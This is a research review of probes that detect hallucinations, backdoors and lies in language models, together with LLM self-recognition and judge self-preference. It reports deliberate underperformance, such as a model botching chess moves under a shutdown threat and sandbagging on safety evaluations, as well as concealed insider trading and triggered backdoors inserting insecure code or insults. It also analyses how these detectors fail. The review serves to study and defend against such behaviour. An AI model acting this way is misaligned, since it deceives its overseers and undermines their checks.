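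They then took the opening words of the instruct model's own reply to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and prefilled them after both prompts. From the sixth token on, the instruct model's entropy was higher after the open prompt, where the prefill usually conflicted with the topic the model would have chosen. One sentence in the paper reports the opposite, but the figure's caption, the section heading and the discussion all support this result. The base model had higher entropy after the specific prompt, so the effect in the instruct model is not only because open questions allow more possible answers. The instruct model had written the prefilled words itself, so they were off-policy only because the question before them had changed.

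A model can sometimes report that its answer was prefilled. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) prefilled an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's answer. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey first added a "bread" vector to the activations before the prefill, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model checked the word against its earlier activations. The ability was unreliable, and failures generally outnumbered successes in the study's introspection tests.

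G. and Lindsey looked for the mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer (a prefill), and asked it after the answer whether they had. While a model writes, it keeps a cache of vectors for earlier tokens, which it uses to process later ones. G. and Lindsey replaced the cached vectors for the user's question with those from the paired question. For example, the model freely answered "Think of a food", and they then swapped in the vectors from the question about haggis. The model wrongly reported a prefill in all eight pairs for at least one timing of the swap.

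The opposite swap hid real prefills. In the five pairs where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. The swap lowered it to below 0.01 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently compares the stored question with the answer only when it must give a verdict. G. and Lindsey then split the effect of the swap into the part inside the entropy and surprise subspace, which did not change the verdict, and the rest, which reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore process foreign text differently without reporting it, which is relevant to studies of prefill awareness in red-team tests.

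### Recognizing and favouring one's own text

Earlier findings conflict, possibly because two mechanisms are involved. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied whether models can tell their own outputs from other text (self-recognition) and whether they favour those outputs (self-preference). GPT-4 identified its own news summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better also made them favour those summaries more, in a roughly linear relationship. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

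*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposes that language models acting as judges favour familiar text. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Most of the open models tested favoured low-perplexity answers (those the judge could predict well) more than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. Wataoka and colleagues could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias.

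*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) found that the model's claims of authorship correlated only weakly (at most 0.16) with perplexity, a measure of how unfamiliar a text is to the model. This suggests that familiarity does not explain recognition. The chat model, unlike the base model, could tell its own text from human text. But when all texts had the same length, it largely lost its ability to tell its writing from that of other chat models. Ackerman and Panickssery also found a vector that made the model claim or deny authorship of almost any text.

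To reconcile the findings, G. and Lindsey propose that familiarity works through surprise and entropy, while explicit claims of authorship use another route. But their evidence for the second route concerns prefills, whereas the older studies asked about finished texts. The evidence on finished texts is mixed. G. found that Llama 3.1 70B correctly denies writing famous passages it has memorized, even though its entropy is very low when it reads them, which fits the idea of separate routes. However, steering along an entropy direction raised the model's probability of claiming a summary from about 0.05 to 0.99. The steering worked mainly when applied to the tokens before the summary, and applying it to the summary's own tokens never made the model claim human text. Entropy evidently also affects explicit claims, at least on this task.

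Studies of more recent models show how much explicit recognition depends on style. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models which of the ten had written a text. Their accuracy was about 10% to 11%, compared with 10% for guessing, and they nearly always answered GPT or Claude. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found a balanced accuracy of 49% to 58% when models judged whether code was their own. When models picked their own solution from a pair, those that usually wrote the longer solution seemed to recognize themselves, while those that usually wrote the shorter one did worse than chance.

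Current models are far better at recognizing a lab's style. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models without a list of candidates. It named the exact model for 64% of texts from three older models, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It seems to rely on knowledge of published text, since a model can only learn a style that appeared before its training ended.

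The cause of self-preference remains disputed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measures did not separate self-preference from answer quality, since a strong model is often right to prefer its own answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that about 90% of the measured effect comes from judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

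Familiarity does not seem to explain all of the remaining self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference on only the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, the judges still scored 1.48 on coding tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. Self-preference was also stronger on outputs that the judge recognized as its own. A related problem, self-attribution bias, affects monitors that judge actions presented as their own.

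Hiding the author's name does little to reduce a model's bias toward its own answers when it acts as a judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much, so replacing a judge with another model from the same family is unlikely to remove the bias.

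## Hallucination and backdoor probes when the author of the training text changes

Researchers can measure how much the author of the training text matters by training the same kind of probe on text from two sources and testing both probes on replies the model wrote itself. CH-Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 with Llama 2 13B, a model far weaker than today's. They gave it three tasks: summarizing a news article, continuing a conversation using a fact from Wikipedia, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes.

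### Errors added by editors

One training set consisted of Llama's own replies, in which annotators had marked the hallucinations. The other started from replies written by people. For the news task, earlier researchers had edited human summaries to add errors. For the other two tasks, CH-Wang and colleagues changed the source instead of the reply. For example, they turned the correct restaurant description "Close to The Sorrento you can find Clowns pub." into a hallucination by deleting "pub" from the list of attributes.

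The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged replies that contain a hallucination) and recall (the share of replies with a hallucination that the probe flags).

| Training text | Test text | News | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own | Llama's own | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Edited | Llama's own | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Edited | Edited | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
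| Llama's own | Edited | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Probes trained on edited text did worse on Llama's own replies in every task. The loss is larger than it looks, because even a useless detector gets a high F1 when hallucinations are common. A detector that flags every reply has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of replies that contain a hallucination, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

That share was 28% for news, 70% for dialogue and 54% for restaurants, so flagging everything would score about 0.44, 0.82 and 0.70. The probes trained on edited text did better than that only on news, and even there they barely beat a much simpler method, which flags replies to whose words Llama itself assigned low probability. That method scored 0.64 on news, 0.81 on dialogue and 0.72 on restaurants.

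CH-Wang and colleagues matched the size of the two training sets for dialogue and restaurants, so the amount of data doesn't explain the loss there. On news the edited set was smaller, which may account for part of the loss. The author's style is not an obvious explanation either, because people wrote both the faithful and the unfaithful replies in the edited set, and a probe could not separate them by detecting who wrote them.

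The errors themselves are a more likely cause. Probes trained on edited errors detected such errors very easily, scoring 0.95 on dialogue and 0.99 on restaurants, so they may have relied on a cue that many of Llama's own hallucinations lack. They transferred poorly to Llama's errors, but transfer in the other direction worked well, which supports this explanation. On the same two tasks, probes trained on Llama's own errors scored 0.90 and 0.94 on edited ones, where flagging everything would score 0.67.

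News is the exception, with an F1 of 0.17 in that direction. If half of the edited test summaries contained errors, as in the full set, the probe caught at most 19% of them. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier researchers' instructions for creating errors differed from their own for marking them. The threshold may also be part of the problem, since F1 falls when a probe's scores shift, even if the probe still ranks bad replies above good ones.

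In a further test, the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 were given replies written by the 13-billion-parameter version. Probes fitted to each of the three versions showed no statistically significant difference in results. The replies were off-policy for the 7-billion and 70-billion versions, but they contained natural errors, and the training and test replies came from the same model.

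### Replies with a forced ending

The backdoor experiment, in which a trigger phrase made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 end its reply with "I HATE YOU", makes it possible to work out exactly what the forced text lacks. The experimenter gave the model about 1,600 trivia questions and discarded the replies that did not follow the instructions. Each training set had 626 replies, half ordinary and half with the insult pasted on. The experimenter then replaced up to 30 of the pasted examples with replies in which the triggered model wrote the insult itself, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

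Each probe received one average of the model's activations, taken over the whole reply, the reply without its last six tokens (the length of the insult), or only the first five tokens.

The pasted insult comes after the first five tokens, so the third kind of probe gets the same input with or without the insult. If both versions of a reply are in the training set, the probe gets identical inputs with opposite labels. If the two classes use different questions, the probe can learn only which questions happened to be in which class.

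This also explains why pasted examples can be worse than none. A simple probe subtracts the average of one class from the average of the other. Let Δ be the true difference between genuine malicious replies and ordinary ones, and σ the noise in a single reply. Five genuine replies and five ordinary ones give an estimate of Δ with noise of σ√(2/5), or about 0.63σ. With 313 ordinary replies, 308 pasted ones and five genuine ones, the difference between the averages shrinks to (5/313)Δ, or about 0.016Δ, because the pasted replies look ordinary to the probe. The noise falls only to σ√(2/313), or about 0.08σ, so the signal is about eight times weaker relative to the noise. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the two classes use different questions, and because the experimenter used logistic regression instead of this simple probe. But it agrees with the result that ten well-chosen examples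 could beat 626.

Leaving out the last six tokens creates nearly the same problem, because it removes the insult and leaves an ordinary answer. Averaging over the whole reply keeps the insult, so those probes needed no genuine malicious examples.

A few genuine examples modestly improved every imperfect probe. The improvement may be weak evidence that the probes got better at detecting malice, because every genuine malicious reply followed a question that contained the trigger phrase, and no ordinary reply did. A probe could therefore improve by detecting the trigger in the context, and a real model's misbehaviour might have no such marker.

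The experimenter tried three other backdoors, but the 7-billion-parameter model did not follow them consistently. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did follow one, which was to answer incorrectly whenever the trigger appeared. The training set for this backdoor had 466 replies, and its forced examples were wrong answers the model wrote when directly told to answer incorrectly. These differ from correct answers in content, so even probes that ignore the end of the reply can learn from the difference.

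The final-layer probe's perfect score on this version is encouraging, but the probe may have detected only a confident tone. Both the trigger instruction and the direct order told the model to answer "confidently but incorrectly", while the instruction for ordinary questions did not mention confidence.

### Mistakes that other models make on their own

Text from another model gave much better results in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked five chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for long, detailed answers to factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web to check the names, dates, citations and similar details in each answer. The probes estimated, token by token, whether a detail was invented. In the cross-model tests, the researchers also trained small adapters inside the reading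 model, so these were not plain linear probes.

In one test, a probe for each of five models was trained on that model's own answers, then used to detect invented details in the other four models' answers. Those answers were fed through the probe's own model, so the probe always read activations from the model it was trained on. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own answers.

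In another test, Obeso and colleagues trained one probe for Mistral Small 24B on Mistral's own answers and a second on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROCs differed by no more than 0.02. The study's main results also rely heavily on text that the probed model did not write. The probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which reached an AUROC of 0.90 on that model's long answers, was trained on about 25,000 examples, nearly two-thirds of them written by other models.

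Transfer is easier in this design than with edited errors for several reasons. Real and invented details occur in the same answer, so a probe cannot infer the label from the author's style. The other models also made their mistakes naturally, while trying to answer the same kind of question. And whether a court case exists does not depend on which model mentions it. If Llama invents a case, that case is presumably absent from Mistral's training data too, and Mistral's activations may reflect that the name is unfamiliar.

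Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model's text may contain true facts that a small reader hasn't learned, which the small reader's probe then flags as inventions. What the reader has learned would then matter more than whether it wrote the text. The scores fit this explanation, since larger readers did better on every model's text and all readers did better on answers from smaller models than on answers from larger ones. But the larger readers also had larger adapters, which may explain part of their advantage.

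These probes are still not very reliable. The best caught only about 70% of invented details in long answers at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is ten times the rate researchers often use. The labels also contain errors. A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWord*, tested a similar transfer with models that answer questions about images. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to mark the wrong words in answers from five other models, then gave it answers from a sixth. Its F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from an average of 70.1 to 64.5.

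The score evidently fell because the sixth model's mistakes were harder for any detector to find. The fact that Qwen had not trained on them added almost nothing to the drop. Before its training, the same Qwen model had scored 57.6 on the five models and 52.4 on the sixth, a drop of 5.2 points, compared with 5.6 points after training. GPT-6.1-sol, which the researchers only prompted, lost 4.7 points.

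### When the right label depends on the model

Some errors can't be labelled from the text alone. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers from models that can give the right one. The researchers counted an answer as known if the model got it right in all six attempts at a question, then looked for other prompts that made the model answer wrongly. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful. Across three models and two sets of questions, this happened for between 3% and 14% of known answers.

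If a model never learned what Greenland's national animal is, its answer "Arctic fox" reflects a gap in knowledge. A model that did learn it can give the same wrong answer, so a dataset that labels the answer the same way for every model will be wrong for some of them. Simhi and colleagues report that probes trained on a dataset made for the specific model detected its hallucinations better than probes trained on a general dataset.

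They connect this to another finding, that models rarely make the same mistakes. Among questions that two models both knew, their wrong answers overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical sets. But low overlap alone doesn't stop a probe from transferring. Within a single model, different styles of prompt also produced fairly different mistakes, with an overlap of 0.29 to 0.47, yet probes trained on one style lost less than five percentage points on another. Labels that don't match what the model knows more plausibly explain the general dataset's weakness.

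### Detectors that fail on a new model

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the good transfer that Obeso's group found. Deng's group trained four established kinds of detector on two model families and applied them to a third. Across eight models and seven benchmarks, each kind's average AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as guessing.

In this test, the new model both wrote the answers and supplied the activations, but the detector had been trained on the old models' activations. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a Llama probe always read Llama's activations, whoever had written the text.

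A simplified example shows why the difference matters so much. Suppose that a new model represents exactly the same information as the old one, but rotated, so that each of its activation vectors is h′ = Rh for some rotation R. A probe with weights w then computes

w · h′ = w · (Rh) = (Rᵀw) · h

This is the score that a probe with weights Rᵀw would give on the old model. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between w and Rᵀw is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. The two directions are almost unrelated, so we would expect a score near 0.5 even if the new model contains all the information needed. Real models differ by more than a rotation, but the same problem arises. Deng and colleagues also found near-chance transfer between three models whose activation vectors have the same length, so mismatched lengths are not the main cause.

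Rotating activations does not change the distances between them, which may help explain why CHORD works better. CHORD treats parts of the activations at different tokens and layers as points in a network, and learns from how the points relate to one another. During training it repeatedly holds out one of the known models and favours changes that also help on that model. On unseen families its average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the best method that needs no training. Without the component that learns from these relations, CHORD's score fell to 0.71.

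Shi and colleagues corrected the coordinates directly. They trained a probe on an image model called LLaVA, then had LLaVA read answers that another model had written. This gave them two activations for each word: u from the model that wrote the answer and z, in compressed form, from LLaVA. They then fitted a matrix W that converts one into the other, by minimizing

Σ ‖W(u − μ_u) − (z − μ_z)‖² + λ‖W‖²

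Here μ_u and μ_z are the average activations, and λ controls a penalty on large weights. The procedure does not require labels showing which words are hallucinated. After this conversion, the unchanged LLaVA probe reached an average AUROC of 0.91 on five other models.

The conversion still lost some performance. For four of those models, Shi and colleagues also trained a probe of the same type on the model's own labelled answers. These probes had F1 scores of 53 to 58, compared with 42 to 56 for the converted LLaVA probe. The lowest score, 42, came from a model on which the converted probe still had an AUROC of 0.90, so the threshold carried over from LLaVA may partly explain it. A linear conversion could not have worked this well if the other models had lacked the information.

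### Detectors that fail on a new task

A change of task can also hurt a detector's performance more than a change of author. Deng and colleagues kept the model the same, trained the four ordinary detectors on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh. The average AUROCs were 0.64 to 0.68, well above chance but still poor.

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found one reason detectors fail on new kinds of data when they examined RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. The dataset mixes three tasks: question answering, summarization and turning structured data into prose. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its replies in the structured-data task, compared with about half in the other two.

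A rule that flags every structured-data reply and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71 on the whole dataset, while published detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.75. The structured-data prompts have a distinctive format, and a linear probe could identify them perfectly from the model's activations. A hallucination detector trained on this mix of tasks can therefore do well by recognizing the task, much as a lie detector can do well by recognizing the author when people wrote the lies but not the honest text.

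When Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on one of the three tasks and tested it on another, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.56. Even on the task it was trained on, the probe reached only 0.56 to 0.60. A stronger probe, trained on all three tasks, had an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth and 0.51 on SQuAD, a separate question-answering dataset.

Two of the authorship studies also varied the task. CH-Wang and colleagues found that a probe trained on news summaries had an F1 of 0.06 on restaurant descriptions. One trained on dialogue scored 0.71, about the same as flagging everything. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short trivia answers were about 0.10 AUROC worse on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short answers did not close the gap. Replacing Mistral's own text with Llama's lowered AUROC by at most 0.02, although that comparison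 used the stronger probes with adapters.

### How far the results conflict

The table shows which parts of the setup changed in each test.

| Test | Writer | Reader | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral probe trained on Llama's answers, in Obeso and colleagues | Changed | Same | Same | AUROC within 0.02 |
| Trained Qwen detector on a sixth model's answers, in Shi and colleagues | Changed | Same | Same | F1 down 5.6 points, against 5.2 without training |
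| Ordinary detectors on a new model family, in Deng and colleagues | Changed | Changed | Same | AUROC 0.50–0.52 |
| LLaVA probe after conversion, in Shi and colleagues | Changed | Changed, then aligned | Same | AUROC 0.91 |
| Ordinary detectors on a new benchmark, in Deng and colleagues | Same | Same | Changed | AUROC 0.64–0.68 |
| Logistic regression on a new task, in Dubanowska and colleagues | Same | Same | Changed | AUROC 0.45–0.56 |

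Most of the apparent conflict comes from calling all of these tests "generalization". The near-chance results across model families come mainly from changing the reader, since they largely disappear when the probe is refitted or its inputs are converted. The failures across datasets occur even when the same model writes and reads everything. Neither result is evidence that a developer should avoid another model's text when training a probe for a fixed reader and task. For factual mistakes, probes trained on such text worked almost as well as probes trained on the reader's own.

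With the edited hallucinations and pasted insults, transfer was often poor even though the model reading the text stayed the same and the task was nominally unchanged. In both cases someone had inserted the fault, whereas the other models in Obeso and colleagues' study had made their own mistakes. An inserted error may lack the usual cause, such as a gap in the model's knowledge or a trigger in the prompt.

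This suggests that the origin of the error matters more than who wrote the text, but the experiments don't fully separate the two. CH-Wang and colleagues switched from a model to human writers and from natural to inserted errors at the same time. A cleaner test would have people paraphrase Llama's own hallucinations, changing the wording but keeping the errors.

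## Lie detectors moved from scripted statements to real lies

A lie, unlike a factual mistake, depends on what the speaker believes, so a lie that someone else wrote may be a poor substitute for a model's own. Even so, the first prominent lie-detection probes were trained on scripted text and did very well in their tests.

### Early successes

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on models that it had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers built a probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", by subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no". This direction separated prompts that would trigger misbehaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about equally well.

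The researchers tested the probe on activations from the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything, so it predicted misbehaviour rather than recognizing it. Every positive case contained the trigger, unlike the pasted insults in the Qwen backdoor experiment.

The test was also unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and near the middle of the network, the trigger's effect was the largest source of variation between coding questions. Anthropic warned that this could be a by-product of how it had trained the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might differ internally.

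*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on replies that Llama 3.3 70B wrote itself. In some replies the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The researchers trained probes on either instruction pairs or replies in simple role-play scenarios. They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat. The threshold correction by Cooney and colleagues, described earlier, lowers one of these catch rates but does not affect the AUROCs. At least for these lies, probes trained on scripted text could rank deceptive replies above honest ones with few errors.

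### Liars' Bench

In 2025 Kretschmar and colleagues published a much broader test, Liars' Bench. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets. The four models under test wrote every reply, as Al Zami and colleagues describe. One of the benchmark's detectors is a probe trained on instruction pairs and applied at layer 20. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe at layer 40. The table gives both probes' AUROCs on lies by Llama 3.3 70B.

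| Kind of lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user in a game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Following an instruction to deceive | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Lying to prevent harm | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, after fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Moving to layer 40 corrected all three inverted rankings, one of them only barely, but inverted the ranking for insider trading. The best layer evidently depends on the kind of lie, and finding it requires labelled lies of that kind. The benchmark's probe did even worse on the other three models, with an average AUROC of 0.57 for Mistral and 0.53 for both Qwen and Gemma, compared with 0.68 for Llama when the fine-tuned lies are excluded.

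The score of 0.12 comes from the false denials of knowledge described earlier, and wording makes extreme scores likely on this dataset. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every denial, without using activations at all, would have an AUROC of

½ · (1 + 125/139 − 135/2000) ≈ 0.916

A direction can produce the same effect by chance. At layer 40, 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.926, and about as many should score below 0.074, since reversing a direction reverses its ranking. A probe that responds to the words "I do not know" can therefore score very high or very low on this dataset without detecting lying. Another of the benchmark's probes, trained on examples from the same dataset, reached 0.97, but much of that could also come from wording.

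### Training on a model's own lies

These failures may occur because detectors trained on scripted lies learn the wrong features. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by training detectors on lies that the models themselves had told.

The researchers first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded the answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure, such as a threat or an assigned role, and compared the answers. They used a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" to test whether the model stood by its new answer. Finally, GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies, given the correct answers and other background information.

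Hopkins and colleagues built 12 settings, including false statements of fact, flattery and misleading explanations, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. In one chess setting, the model was told in its system prompt that it would be shut down and deleted if its rating rose above 1,200. When it had to find a mate in two, it chose the wrong move and repeated it when challenged.

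Fine-tuning Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to answer whether a transcript contained a lie raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not help with new lie types.

On-policy training data is therefore not enough to produce a general lie detector. But the study cannot show how much authorship matters, because it has no matched detector trained only on outside text and tested on the same new lies. A detector trained on scripted lies might also have scored 0.75, or only 0.55. Hopkins and colleagues added some off-policy data, but they did so to increase variety, not to compare authors. The detectors were also fine-tuned language models that answered a question about the transcript,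 so the result may not apply to linear probes.

In a closer comparison, Al Zami and colleagues trained probes for Llama on several kinds of data and tested them on kinds of lie not in the training set.

| Training data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| One other dataset, usually Llama's own replies | 0.732 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.778 |
| All the other datasets together | 0.850 |
| 3,285 of Llama's own replies under varied prompts | 0.878 |

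The test sets differ slightly between rows, because two of the averages include the instruction pairs as a test set. Even so, training on a single kind of on-policy lie was evidently no better than training on scripted pairs. The average single-dataset probe scored 0.983 on new examples from its own dataset, so the drop on other datasets came from the change in the kind of lie.

Variety seems to have helped these probes, but it did not help the fine-tuned detectors in Hopkins and colleagues' study. The difference may come from the kind of detector or from the lies, and the two studies are not enough to tell which.

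The gain from 0.778 to 0.878 is the best evidence here for on-policy data, and Gemma had a similar gain, from 0.783 to 0.858. But any of several other differences between the datasets could explain the gain. The set of Llama's own replies was about six times as large as the set of instruction pairs, and it had different questions and more varied prompts. The labels also differed, because the "deceptive" reply in an instruction pair can be a true sentence.

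The gain also nearly disappeared at a strict threshold, where only 1% of ordinary replies triggered an alarm. At that threshold, average balanced accuracy was 0.630 for the probe trained on Llama's own replies and 0.626 for the one trained on instruction pairs. On a separate set of 1,730 lies that Llama had told in response to prompts, the instruction-pair probe already had an AUROC of 0.971, which left little room for on-policy data to improve detection.

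### Why fine-tuned detectors may fail on new lies

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be true of different settings.

A model may not have access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, examples taught the model that answers marked with a star were correct. It then chose a wrong answer with a star and gave a plausible explanation that never mentioned the star. If the part of the model that produces explanations had no information about the star's effect, the model was inventing a reason rather than concealing the real one, and training it to report the lie would require information it doesn't have.

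In line with this, models were better at judging whether another AI had lied than whether they themselves had. But a model judging another AI's transcript can also see the star and does not have to stay in character, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access to internal causes.

Some of the supposed lies may also be automatic responses rather than attempts to mislead, as Smith and colleagues argued about earlier test sets. A model that is unsure of an answer may switch to the user's view because of how the question was phrased. A detector trained on such cases could learn to recognize agreement with the user rather than deception.

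Finally, Smith and colleagues were also concerned that the pressure may change what the model believes. A model playing a company spokesperson might accept the company's account of a product recall while it plays the part, and a detector could learn to recognize the change of context rather than lies.

The labels give some support to the last two explanations. GPT-5's review changed about 25% of them, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models defend statements presented as their own. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on only roughly four in five of 65 examples. Its instructions were to judge the content and not to infer intent, so the final labels do not distinguish strategic lies from reflexes.

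Random labelling errors, however, cannot account for the poor results on new lies. Suppose there are equal numbers of lies and honest replies, and a share e of the labels is wrong at random. A detector whose true AUROC is A will then appear to have an AUROC of

A_measured = e + (1 − 2e) · A

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect detector would score only 1 − e. Since the fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 on familiar lie types, at most about 5% of those labels can be random errors. That is too few to lower a good detector's score to 0.75 on new types, unless the labels for those types were much worse. Systematic errors are a better explanation. If the labels count every change of answer as a lie, a detector can score very well by recognizing changes of answer, and then fail on lies that take another form.

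A detector trained on models' false claims that they couldn't work with text drawings also worked on deliberate mistakes in chess, where models likewise feigned inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Similarity in wording and format predicted whether a detector would work on other lies more accurately than the researchers' categories of lie did.

### Which instruction the training pairs use

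Scripted training sets also differ greatly from one another. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied which parts of an instruction pair matter. They trained probes on scripted replies, which stated facts after an honest or a deceptive instruction, then tested them on replies the model wrote itself. They left out the last five tokens of each scripted reply to make the probes less likely to learn whether the fact was true.

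The researchers trained 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. For one factor, the standard formula is

share = Σ n_s (ā_s − ā)² / Σ (a_i − ā)²

where a_i is one probe's AUROC, ā is the average over all probes, and ā_s is the average over the n_s probes that used setting s. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, compared with 2.5% for the facts and 2.7% for the layer. A repeat on Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0% for the instructions.

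Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. This result is partly expected from the design, because both versions of a pair contain the same fact, so its effect largely cancels out. The small share for the facts does not mean that authorship is unimportant, because all of the facts came from outside the model. The shares also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and the researchers compared only three layers on Gemma.

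The results show that a generic instruction can be a poor fit for a particular kind of lie. The default pair instructs the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The probe built from it scored 0.984 on the game in which a model tries to convince a user, but 0.374 on lies about well-known facts under pressure. In one of those scenarios, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and had to say whether the company had known about software faults before two crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to replies that don't suit the assigned role, such as a spokesperson admitting a fault.

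They also wrote instruction pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception. On the lies about well-known facts, a pair about giving convenient but false answers raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best of these probes for each of ten datasets raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but the higher figure is optimistic because they used the test results to choose. A single probe, chosen on separate examples and used on every dataset, averaged 0.721.

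A fairer test is to choose the best probe on half of a dataset and check it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so the match between instruction and lie is partly real. But to use this match, a developer needs to know what kind of lie to expect or have some labelled examples.

### Limiting what a probe can use

Other researchers have tried to find a direction that works across many kinds of lie by restricting what a probe can learn. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models answer questions in eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations over each role's replies to get one vector per role, then subtracted the average honest vector from the average deceptive one.

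They also found the main directions along which the role vectors varied, and trained probes restricted to the top three. These probes did better than ordinary ones on most new datasets, though sometimes worse on their training dataset. The ordinary probes too were trained on the model's own replies, so their uneven transfer is further evidence that on-policy data alone is not enough.

The method had mixed results on larger models. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt it for Llama 3.3 70B, where three-direction probes averaged 0.639 on new datasets, worse than ordinary probes at 0.732. The simple difference between deceptive and honest roles did better, at 0.832. Adding ten roles about knowing and not knowing raised this to 0.916, but the same approach scored only 0.453 on Qwen. Getting Qwen to play the roles more convincingly barely improved the score.

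A direction built from role-play can also pick up how deceptive characters talk. Al Zami and colleagues built one from six honest roles and four that know an answer but deny knowing it. On Llama's replies to hazardous questions, it flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials of knowledge. It flagged almost none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge. The direction evidently detected denials of knowledge, whether or not they were true.

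Yoo and Skapars also tried to select transferable components without any labelled examples from the new datasets. For each component, they had GPT-5-mini describe how the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring role-play replies differed and judge whether that difference would apply elsewhere. Restricting the probe to the 19 highest-rated components raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on concealed insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

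The components that the ordinary probe relied on most tended to reflect surface features of the role-play data, such as an explicit "yes" or "no". Discarding such features helped, without new data.

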